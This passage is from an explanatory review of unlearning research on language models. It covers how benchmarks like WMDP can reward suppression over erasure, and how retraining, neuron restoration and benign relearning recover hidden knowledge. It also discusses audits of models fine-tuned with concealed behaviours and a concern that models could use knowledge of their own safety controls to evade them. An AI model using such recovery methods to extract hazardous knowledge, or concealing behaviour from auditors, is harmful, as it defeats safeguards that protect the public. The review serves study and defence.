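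The repair did not recover the rest of the score. In the influenza example, the original model had named a mutation, while the repaired one wrote in fluent English that no such mutation was known. Arditi and Chughtai call the remaining loss "deep" unlearning. They suspect that RMU made some neurons that had contributed to correct answers produce noise instead, so removing the noise doesn't restore their contribution. Their preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive. A different repair might also have recovered more, so the remaining loss doesn't show that the knowledge was erased.

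Unlearned models could also be refusing to answer in a disguised way. A forum post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested whether unlearning and refusal depend on the same mechanism. In the only model where the experiment worked, which used a variant of RMU, no knowledge came back, so the two mechanisms appear to be separate. The post also found that RMU and another method made models refuse less often, a side effect that a WMDP score wouldn't reveal.

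### The right answer still in first place

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined a much larger set of 23 public models that other researchers had put through unlearning. They used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The study came out of Anthropic's fellowship program for researchers and appeared on the company's Alignment Science blog in November 2026.

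The models appeared to have forgotten the hazardous knowledge when given the standard test, which shows a model a question with four labelled options and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Their accuracy fell toward 25%, the score expected from guessing, while their general performance held up, according to an Argentine news report, Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

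Shone and Dunlap then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

The two measures can give different results because choosing a letter takes more steps. The model has to work out the answer, match it to one of the options and output that option's letter. Interference at any of these steps can make it choose the wrong letter. The second measure only requires the text of the right answer to remain more likely than the text of the wrong answers. The table uses invented probabilities to show how this could happen for one question.

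| What the model assigns a probability to | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The letter, before unlearning | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| The letter, after unlearning | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| The full text, before unlearning | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The full text, after unlearning | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Unlearning has made the right answer a thousand times less likely, but the wrong answer has become less likely too, and the right one is still ten times as likely as the wrong one. The model can therefore still tell right answers from wrong ones, but it would almost never write the right answer, so a user might not be able to get it by asking.

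The 14 models put the right text first on more than half of the questions. Luck doesn't explain this, because a model with no relevant knowledge would do so on about a quarter. The wording of the answers might explain part of the result. Right answers sometimes sound more natural than wrong ones, so the original model may have got some questions right without knowing the subject, and unlearning the subject wouldn't remove that advantage.

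### Noise on one subject, suppression near the output

To find out how the scores fell, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in the unlearned models with the same neurons in the originals. Neurons are the individual units of the feed-forward layers. Each neuron has a fixed vector wᵢ, which it adds to the model's running activations h in proportion to how strongly it fires, aᵢ:

h ← h + Σ aᵢwᵢ

Only the vector's strength changes with the text, so a neuron that fires much more strongly than before pushes the activations much further in the same direction.

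The methods that did best on the standard test made certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text, while leaving them weak on other text. Shone and Dunlap liken this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which here is the subject of the text. As in RMU, the resulting noise disrupts the calculation of the answer.

A few neurons can produce a lot of noise. Suppose 30 neurons normally each add 0.1 in roughly the same direction, for a total of 3, to an activation of length 10. If a hazardous question makes them fire 50 times more strongly, they add 150, and normalization then shrinks the useful content to about a fifteenth of its size. On a question about cooking, the same neurons would still add only 3, so scores on general benchmarks barely change.

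Models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, its simplified version SimNPO or a method called TAR instead seemed to compute the right answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end. According to a Chinese report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), neurons that had already been active on all kinds of text fired 3 to 50 times more strongly than before, and up to hundreds of times more strongly under TAR. Because these neurons respond to all kinds of text, the damage spread beyond cybersecurity.

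One might expect gradient ascent and NPO to cause late suppression, because both train the model to give particular text a lower output probability. A change near the output can do this without disturbing the earlier steps that produce the answer. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong one by 3 points in the middle of the network. If late layers take 5 points off the right answer, it ends up 2 points behind, even though the earlier layers work as before.

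### Uncovering knowledge or putting it back

Strongly firing neurons might be a by-product of unlearning rather than the cause of the low scores. To check, the researchers restored a few dozen of these neurons to their earlier state in some of the models, roughly one in ten thousand of each model's about 460,000 neurons. Some of the lost answers then ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

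Restoring neurons copies part of the original model, so it could have put lost knowledge back rather than uncovered knowledge that was still there. Shone and Dunlap's companion study of neurons makes this unlikely. For 15 of the 18 facts it tested, removing the fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网. A few dozen neurons would barely hold one such fact, let alone a set of answers about cybersecurity.

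A similar experiment to the one Arditi and Chughtai ran on RMU used models trained with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. In these models, unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. When the researchers removed only that shift, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

The K-FADE and CUT models started below one half, so they were among the nine models outside the group of 14, if those percentages refer to the same set of questions. Yet a single correction returned most of the right answers to first place. A low ranking of the answer texts is therefore weak evidence of erasure, and more than 14 of the models may have kept the knowledge.

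### Why the test rewards hiding

The companion study also shows that a change that reaches the fact itself can make a model lose the right answer. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that help a model recall Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It had lost the particular answer but kept the surrounding knowledge, and it gave a plausible substitute. In the 14 unlearned models, by contrast, the ranking of the right answer mostly survived.

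Changing a fact this precisely is difficult because facts share neurons. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on questions about who wrote the fourth gospel, making the word "John" more likely in both cases. Disabling it to make the model forget the program would also weaken its answer about the gospel.

Shared neurons make it hard to truly remove knowledge, and WMDP gives developers little reason to try. Unlearning methods train on a collection of cybersecurity texts, but the test covers cybersecurity more generally, so a method has to affect facts that may not appear in those texts. A mechanism that detects the subject and adds noise can do this easily, whereas removing only what came from the texts would leave many of the tested facts in place.

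Judged against a reference model, leaving them in place might even be correct, because other training texts also cover cybersecurity. WMDP tests for what Rezaei and colleagues call concept-level unlearning, rather than the removal of particular documents. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap make the related point that a method that truly erased the dangerous information might not do well on current tests.

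They also suspect that a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that goes beyond the material marked for removal. They suggest isolating dangerous material as soon as training begins instead. But results from 23 models can't show that complete removal is impossible. As the business publication Inc. Russia points out, the results apply to particular models and methods.

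The study doesn't measure how dangerous the surviving knowledge is. Its questions were multiple-choice, and picking the right answer from four is much easier than planning and completing an intrusion. The researchers did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. All 23 were public research models, and none were Anthropic's commercial systems.

### Detecting what is still there

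Restoring neurons reveals suppressed knowledge only if someone finds the right ones. A developer would prefer a measurement that doesn't require a successful repair. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, proposed one in November 2026. They give a model a question about a subject, such as Harry Potter, and then a version of the question with the identifying details removed. They subtract one set of activations from the other:

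Δvᵢ = h(question i) − h(anonymized question i)

Most of the effect of the wording cancels out, leaving mainly the effect of the subject. The differences from many questions should point in similar directions if the model has knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it has none.

The link between ignorance and scatter is partly a matter of geometry. Rescale the differences to length 1, and let r be the effective number of directions they occupy. The average squared distance between two of them, D², then satisfies

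D² ≥ 2 − 2/r

If they all point the same way, r is 1 and the distance can be zero. If they occupy ten directions, D² is at least 1.8, close to the value of 2 for vectors at right angles. Only experiments can show whether an ignorant model will occupy many directions.

Peleg and colleagues tested ten models with 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about TOFU's invented authors, whom none of the models had encountered. They divided each set into ten batches, found the average direction of each batch, and measured how scattered those directions were, from 0 (all aligned) to 1 (all at right angles). Questions about the invented authors scored 0.69 higher on average, and the method separated the two subjects in every model.

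That result may make the method look better than it is. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five invented authors, since the dataset has only 20 questions about each. Some of the scatter could come from having several unrelated subjects. The researchers added Star Wars and more Harry Potter questions as familiar subjects, but compared them with the same invented authors, so they didn't rule out this explanation.

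Detecting suppressed knowledge is harder than separating familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. The researchers applied five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to three models and three subjects: Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. They then tried to recover the knowledge with four kinds of attack. Putting examples in the prompt recovered less knowledge from models with more scatter. The rank correlation was −0.51 over about 45 cases, so scatter accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in their ranking.

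Other measurements better predicted the success of attacks that manipulated the activations or searched for an effective string of text. The direction of the relationship also depended on the attack, so the same reading may suggest that a model is safe from one attack but vulnerable to another. RMU alters the same activations that the method reads, and the noise may affect the reading whether or not the underlying knowledge survives. None of these cases involved hazardous knowledge.

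Individual neurons were more useful for finding out what fine-tuning had hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap collected 68 small LoRA add-ons, 58 of which gave a model some hidden behavior. Some of the models had learned a secret word and would hint at it but never say it, even when someone guessed correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the models without knowing what each had learned.

According to 凤凰网, the auditor identified the hidden behavior in 40% of audits when it could see only the model's outputs. The rate rose to 61% when it could also push the activations along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75% when it could read neurons as well. The researchers think neurons help because fine-tuning mostly reuses them in the roles they acquired during pretraining, so those roles give clues to the new behavior.

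Claude also graded these audits, using descriptions of what each model had learned. An auditor examining an unlearned model has no such description, so if it finds no hidden knowledge, the knowledge may be gone, or the auditor may have looked at the wrong neurons.

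## Retraining on some facts to see whether others return

Auditing a model by reading its neurons requires knowing which neurons to examine. Retraining avoids this problem because gradient descent finds the relevant weights, but a model retrained on the lost facts may just learn them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, addressed this by retraining on some of the lost facts and testing the model on the others.

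### Why a returning fact was never gone

The test needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the birth years of unrelated people. The experimenter makes the model unlearn all of them, retrains it on a random selection, and asks it about the rest.

Suppose a model knows the birth years of 100 people. After unlearning, it gets about 30% of four-option questions about them right, little better than guessing. The experimenter then retrains it on 80 of the birth years, and it gets 18 of the other 20 right. The chance of doing that well by guessing is less than two in a billion. The 80 birth years give no clue to the other 20, and the model has seen no other text since the unlearning, so the other 20 must still have been in its weights.

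A little arithmetic shows how retraining on some people can bring back others. Suppose the model's memory gives the right year a lead of s points over each of the three wrong ones, and unlearning multiplies every lead by the same factor g. The probability of the right answer is then

p = 1 / (1 + 3e^(−gs))

| State of the model | Stored lead s | Factor g | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5 | 1 | 98% |
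| Suppressed | 5 | 0.05 | 30% |
| Suppressed, then retrained on other people | 5 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Erased | 0 | Any | 25% |

Retraining on the 80 people raises g for everyone, because a larger g lowers the loss on all 80 questions at once. It can't create a lead for a person the model has stored nothing about, so accuracy on erased facts stays at 25%.

Deeb and Roger also give an exact standard for removal. Let Y be the right answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

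I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dates from 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so accuracy on the held-out facts serves as an estimate.

### What came back

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of questions. The first was about the years of major 20th-century events. The second came from MMLU, a standard exam covering dozens of subjects, which the researchers grouped into categories with little in common. The third was a version of WMDP, cut from 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 to remove overlap. The fourth was about the birth years of invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model. For each set, they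 retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, and mainly considered models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material. Their measure of recovery was

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / the same for the original model after retraining

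For everything the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Harsher unlearning didn't stop the facts from returning. With RMU on the historical dates, accuracy on the held-out facts was still high after retraining, even when accuracy on material the model was meant to keep had fallen to 25%.

The 88% recovery rate overstates the share of facts that survived, because it also counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 57%. Guessing would score 25%, so about 80% of the original model's advantage over guessing remains. A model that had lost all the facts and was only guessing would still have a recovery rate of 38%.

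Recovery of the invented birthdays was still high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. The researchers could get at most 31.2% from a model that had never learned the birthdays, so there was little sign of surviving knowledge after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that late fine-tuning stores facts through shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks built on newly taught facts, such as TOFU, overstate how well unlearning works on pretraining knowledge.

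This finding rests on one dataset. In an early version, some names mistakenly appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the lost years. A conference reviewer's question led the researchers to the duplicates, and the result changed when they removed them.

### How hard the test is to fool

Retraining might recover hidden facts only when a model hides a whole subject at once. To test this, the researchers built a model that had to hide facts about individual people. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by training only the second half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set, so the unlearned facts were certainly still in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the retained ones stayed at 82%. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays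 quickly brought accuracy on the rest of the unlearned ones back to 83%.

The test also defeated RepNoise, a method designed to make a model hard to fine-tune, but only after an extensive search for the right training settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a learning rate that is too small recovers nothing, while one that is too large destroys the model. Retraining with one common algorithm recovered nothing from any unlearned model. A model can also resist retraining on the retain set alone but return most of the forgotten content when the attacker also has some of the forget set. An attack may therefore fail more because of its settings or data than because of the model.

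Deeb and Roger acknowledge that even a good attack could miss facts that are hidden one by one in separate places in the model. Their test also can't measure the unlearning of skills such as programming, because training on some parts of a skill improves the others.

### Harmless text that restores lost material

An attacker may be able to recover forgotten material without retraining the model on any of it. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues described "benign relearning", in which training on harmless text brings back what a model had forgotten. They made a model forget a passage of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then trained it on machine-written descriptions of the characters that contained only general facts, such as Harry's date of birth. The model then reproduced the passage.

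A later benchmark called BLUR supported the idea that facts return because the retraining text shares their topic. Text about Harry Potter restored more than text about wizards in general, which restored more than meaningless filler. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the comparison with the same number of training steps for every set of text and recorded the highest recovery from each. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared, and for Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the books. The original three sets differed in size, so a single pass through the larger ones gave the model more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so measuring it at one fixed point could favor one set by chance.

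They then compared topic with sentence structure. They made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and tried to recover the authors' full names, using two kinds of harmless text:

- Questions about the same authors that asked for something else, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- Questions that asked for a full name in the same form as the test, but about authors the model was meant to remember.

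To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − number of changes / length of the longer sentence

By this measure, "350°F" and "450°F" have a similarity of 0.8, because one of their five characters differs. The questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

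Retraining on questions of similar form about other authors was consistently more effective than retraining on questions about the same authors, even though only the latter contained the names to be recovered. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored no names, however long the retraining lasted, while the questions about other authors restored some within a few steps. The pattern was the same for NPO and for SCRUB, which trains a model to depart from its original answers on the forget set. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but retraining restored them completely.

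Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that questions of the same form produce similar activations and push the weights in similar directions. Unlearning a question about a name may teach the model not to answer questions of that form, and retraining on other questions about names then reverses this. Using the same multiple-choice format for retraining and testing may also have helped Deeb and Roger's attack. That wouldn't weaken their conclusion, because learning the format can't give the model a date it no longer stores.

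As a remedy, the researchers propose paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning. They report that this reduces benign relearning, speeds up forgetting and does less damage to other abilities. But it might only make the suppression less dependent on wording, without erasing the facts. The TOFU facts were also learned in late fine-tuning, so the relative importance of topic and form could differ for knowledge learned in pretraining.

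### Predicting recovery without retraining

Retraining a model many times with different settings is expensive, so researchers have looked for a measurement that predicts the outcome. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, proposed J-Access, which uses the Jacobian lens. They ask questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name. When the model doesn't produce the name, they check whether any part of it appears among the ten strongest words that the lens reads from the middle and later layers. If A is the share of questions where this happens, the score is

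J-Access = (A(unlearned) − A(reference)) / (A(original) − A(reference))

A score of 0 means the model matches the reference model, and 1 means it matches the model before unlearning. For example, if the shares were 62% for the model being scored, 20% for the reference model and 80% for the model before unlearning, the score would be (62 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.7.

The researchers measured 398 public models that others had trained to forget TOFU authors with eight methods. The median score was 0.69, where 1 means the names were as visible inside the model as before the training. 85% of the models showed more traces of the names than the reference model. The median was 0 for NPO and 1 for one method that trains models to say they don't know.

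To test whether the score predicted recovery, Song and colleagues retrained some of the models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. They retrained the reference model the same way and subtracted its gains. Models with higher scores tended to recover more facts (a rank correlation of 0.35) and to need fewer steps to do so (−0.70). A version of the score that covered other facts besides names did better, with a correlation of 0.71 among models unlearned by the same method.

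The prediction was weakest among models that had passed a minimal test of forgetting, where a developer would most need it. The correlation for those models was only 0.18. The score was also almost useless for predicting which individual facts would return. That makes sense if unlearning mostly blocks a route that many facts share, like the factor g in the birth-year example, and the researchers give a similar explanation.

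If a low score goes with less recovery, a developer might train for one. When Song and colleagues did this, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of held-out facts that returned rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the facts harder to detect with the lens without removing them. Some models that weren't trained for a low score did much better. In one group, trained with gradient ascent and a retain term, only 2.5% of the facts returned, without an unusual loss of general ability. However, these were TOFU facts, which the models had learned late, and Deeb and Roger had found that the same kind of method works far better on such facts than on those from pretraining.

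Little recovery can also mean that unlearning has ruined the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) developed a way to detect this in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. For each weight θᵢ, they calculate how strongly the loss on a set of texts responds to a small change:

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

They compared these values before and after unlearning on the material to be forgotten, related material to be kept, and general text. A large shift on general text means the damage has spread well beyond the target. They then retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had undergone unlearning on WMDP.

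| Methods | Shift on material to forget | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | At most 0.08% | Under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6–8% | 0.2–2.2% | 6 to 30 points |
| Gradient ascent, with and without a retain term, and LoKU+FILA | 3–14% | 11–15% | 0 to 1.2 points |

Only the middle group had lost the target knowledge while otherwise still working, and it regained much of what it had lost. The first and last groups look equally resistant in the last column because the models in the first had hardly changed, so they had nothing to regain, while those in the last had collapsed. The collapsed models' perplexity on general text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, had risen by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000.

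TRIAGE is more useful for this kind of diagnosis than for prediction. Across the 11 models, those that shifted more on the material to forget tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model can't recover what it never forgot.

### Removing only what is specific to a fact

To pass the held-out test, a developer has to avoid changes that retraining on other facts can reverse. Sondej and Yang (2025) tried to do this in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They had observed that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. One way to make "Paris" less likely is to damage what the model knows about capitals in general. An attacker's training text also mentions capitals, so retraining on it repairs that damage and makes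 "Paris" more likely again.

CIR filters out the general part before changing any weights. In a feed-forward layer, the change to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the incoming activation and the gradient coming back from the loss. CIR finds the average activation and the directions in which activations vary most across the forget set, v₁ to vₖ, and subtracts them:

a(filtered) = a − Σ (a · vⱼ)vⱼ

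It does the same for the gradients. Suppose the activations for Paris and Madrid each have length 1 and share a part that makes up 90% of their squared length. If the gradients were identical, a change aimed at Paris would affect Madrid 90% as much. If the shared part were removed, the change would not affect Madrid.

Sondej and Yang combine this filter with a loss that disrupts the outputs of feed-forward layers on the forget set. They stop unlearning once the loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%. They report that after the models were retrained on other facts, the drop in accuracy from CIR was 80 times as large as the drop from the best rival method on biology questions, and 30 times as large on cybersecurity questions. These ratios are so large partly because the rival method barely lowered accuracy. For example, if it lowered accuracy by half a point, a drop of 40 points would be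 80 times as large.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tested CIR and give plainer figures in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They added their own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), which also leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions before and after retraining Llama 3.1 8B on other questions.

| Questions | Original model | RMU | CIR | CIR with MCU |
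|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 32.7% → 39.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.1% | 46–57% | About 65% | About 64% |

RMU's accuracy returned almost to the original level on two of the three sets. Much less returned with CIR, and CIR with MCU brought accuracy on biology close to the 25% expected from guessing. Both lowered general knowledge scores by about a point or less. However, the filter's effect depends on the loss used with it. When the researchers combined CIR with RMU's loss instead, accuracy on cybersecurity returned to 50.5%.

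Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified linear analysis. If activations vary by an amount σ² along some direction, then after T steps of retraining, the share of the unlearning undone along that direction is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. By the time retraining has undone 95% of the change along a dominant direction, it has undone only about 3% along one with a hundredth of the variance.

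These results could overstate how much knowledge CIR removed. The held-out test works by reversing changes shared across facts, which CIR deliberately avoids making. CIR may have destroyed each fact separately or only hidden each one separately, and Deeb and Roger expected their test to miss the second case. Retraining on the lost facts themselves, alongside a reference model, would help distinguish the two. Xiao and colleagues also leave jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and quantization to future work.

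On the other hand, some of the remaining recovery may come from the model learning to pick long answers during retraining, rather than from knowledge. Among the cybersecurity questions that improved with retraining, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest.

CIR also needs a precise list of what to remove. Sondej and Yang wrote three short sentences for each of 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions. They estimate that real protection would require orders of magnitude more facts, and a public list of those would itself be dangerous. The method assumes that whatever many texts have in common is harmless. This assumption is reasonable when removing facts, but not when removing tendencies such as deception, which may appear in many kinds of text.

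### Moving the weights far away

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used image classifiers small enough that they could also train a reference model without the pictures to be forgotten. They made the classifiers forget unusual pictures of airplanes, since a model can recognize typical ones without having seen them. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures fell to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which included none of those pictures, then raised it to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods. The reference model stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the pictures' influence must have survived the unlearning.

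The methods that resisted retraining best had moved the weights furthest from their original values. Resistance was also linked to a rise in the loss along the straight line between the old weights and the new ones. Without that rise, retraining can easily move the weights back. The researchers therefore added terms to the unlearning loss that reward distance from the original weights, which they call weight-space regularization. Retraining recovered much less after this than after methods that act on outputs or activations. TAR, a method designed to resist retraining, added no protection in the same setting.

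CIR succeeds by disturbing the model as little as possible. This need not contradict it, because distant sets of weights can work equally well, though they are hard to find. A classifier trained on 50,000 small pictures takes little compute to repair after a large change to its weights, while Sondej and Yang found that repairing a damaged language model takes prohibitively long. Siddiqui and colleagues measure the damage by accuracy on new pictures, which doesn't show how a similar change would affect a language model's many other abilities. The collapsed models in the TRIAGE experiments are a warning that large changes can produce resistance while destroying everything else the model can do.

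### Whether suppression is enough

Deeb and Roger argue for removing dangerous information from the weights because developers can't anticipate every jailbreak. RMU, for example, withstood many automated attacks, but people got past it with prompts written by hand. Roger made the wider case in a 2024 essay, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, which Sondej and Yang cite for the concern that models also learn about their own safety controls and might one day use that knowledge to get around them. Keeping the weights private wouldn't help with that, because the model itself would be using the information.

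Ren and colleagues, by contrast, think many commercial uses of a privately held model require only suppressing information, not removing it. Deeb and Roger also accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they object that developers tend to overestimate how hard they have made it.

Removal is the right standard for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't add filters later and the 88% recovery took only a few hundred questions. It is also the right standard when a developer has promised to delete someone's data.

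Suppression suits a hosted model that should stop reciting a novel or giving an outdated baking temperature, because an occasional failure does limited harm and the company can correct it. But keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee that the suppression will last. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, they can retrain it without having a copy. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning for unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning, so the company's own updates could do the same.

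Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon is the hardest case for a hosted model. Outsiders can't retrain the model, but they can keep trying new prompts, and one success may be enough. Suppression can be one layer of protection, along with filters and monitoring. A developer who wants to remove the information can also use distillation, which trains a new network on the suppressed model's outputs.

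## Training a new network: distillation, filtered data and removable modules

At best, output-based unlearning could produce a model whose outputs match those of a reference model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether this would be enough. They pretrained a small model (100 million weights) on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the reference model's probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained.

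When the researchers retrained the bilingual model and the reference model on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division. The researchers also trained a third network, from random weights, to copy the reference model's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model did, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights.

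### Why equal outputs don't mean equal weights

A network with only two weights can show the same effect. Suppose its output is a × b, where b is how strongly it stores a skill and a is how strongly it uses what it stores. Retraining aims for an output of 1, and each step changes the weights by

a ← a + η(1 − ab)b

b ← b + η(1 − ab)a

where η is the step size, here 0.1. The larger b is, the faster a grows.

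| Network | a | b | Output | Steps until the output passes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill suppressed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Skill never learned | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 42 |

Before retraining, both networks output 0, so no test of outputs could tell them apart. Training the suppressed network to match the other one wouldn't change it, because the error and the gradient would be zero and b would stay at 2.

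### Copying behavior into new weights

A developer who had a reference model could simply use it, so Lee and colleagues tried the more realistic case in which the developer has only an unlearned model. They used that model as the "teacher" and trained a "student", a new network with random initial weights, to match its outputs on ordinary pretraining text. The training minimizes KL(teacher ‖ student), which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

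One of the teachers was trained with MaxEnt, a method that teaches a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads unwanted text. This teacher may still have Korean grammar in its weights, but its even probabilities contain no grammar for the student to learn.

The students relearned the lost skills much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a reference model. The results were worst for arithmetic with RMU, the method that scrambles activations. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher. If the teacher still shows some of an unwanted skill, the student can learn it.

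Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, replaces each weight with

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) · θ(unlearned) + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weight to discard. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.80 and a noise value of 0.50 give 0.35. The damaged network then learns from the unlearned model's outputs until it has recovered at least 95% of that model's performance on the material to keep, or has gone through the pretraining text once.

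A larger α makes the lost skill harder to relearn but lengthens the repair. For Korean, resistance to retraining grew roughly in line with the computing spent. For arithmetic, the method helped little until α reached about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant as a model pretrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing. This saving is modest for a large commercial model, unless the company already planned to distill it into a cheaper version.

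The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, after unlearning on WMDP. The model became harder to retrain, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, because the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

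### Whether this is just data filtering

One could object that distilling an unlearned model is a roundabout way to filter training data. An RMU model gives a student only noise to copy on hazardous texts, which has much the same effect as deleting them. A small classifier could find those texts more directly.

Lee and colleagues answer that filtering requires a label for every document, whereas their unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. This is only a partial answer, because a developer can train a classifier on a few labeled documents and use it to label the rest.

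Deleting pages from the training data is not enough when the teacher still gives the old answer, because a student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the text. Suppose a developer deletes every page that gives 350°F for cakes, then distills the original model on what remains. One remaining page says that an unusual cake bakes at 300°F. When predicting that temperature, the original model might give 350°F a probability of 0.6, so the student would learn the usual temperature from a page that doesn't mention it.

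Distillation also lets a developer respond to a problem discovered after pretraining, although the student must still be trained on a large amount of text. The result is largely the same as pretraining a new model on filtered text, because in both cases the new weights are never trained in the unwanted skill, except for whatever the teacher passes on or the filter fails to remove.

### Leaving out the documents

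O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported the largest public test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats.

Their filter starts with a list of suspicious terms that a language model compiled from scientific papers. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass immediately. A classifier then scores the remaining documents and removes those it rates as hazardous. The filtering takes less than 1% as much computing as training the model. For their strictest model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the main pretraining set.

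They also made two stricter versions of the WMDP biology test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original. One version drops questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and compares the probability of each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the version with hidden options, and their scores on general benchmarks did not drop.

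The researchers then retrained the models on biology papers related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

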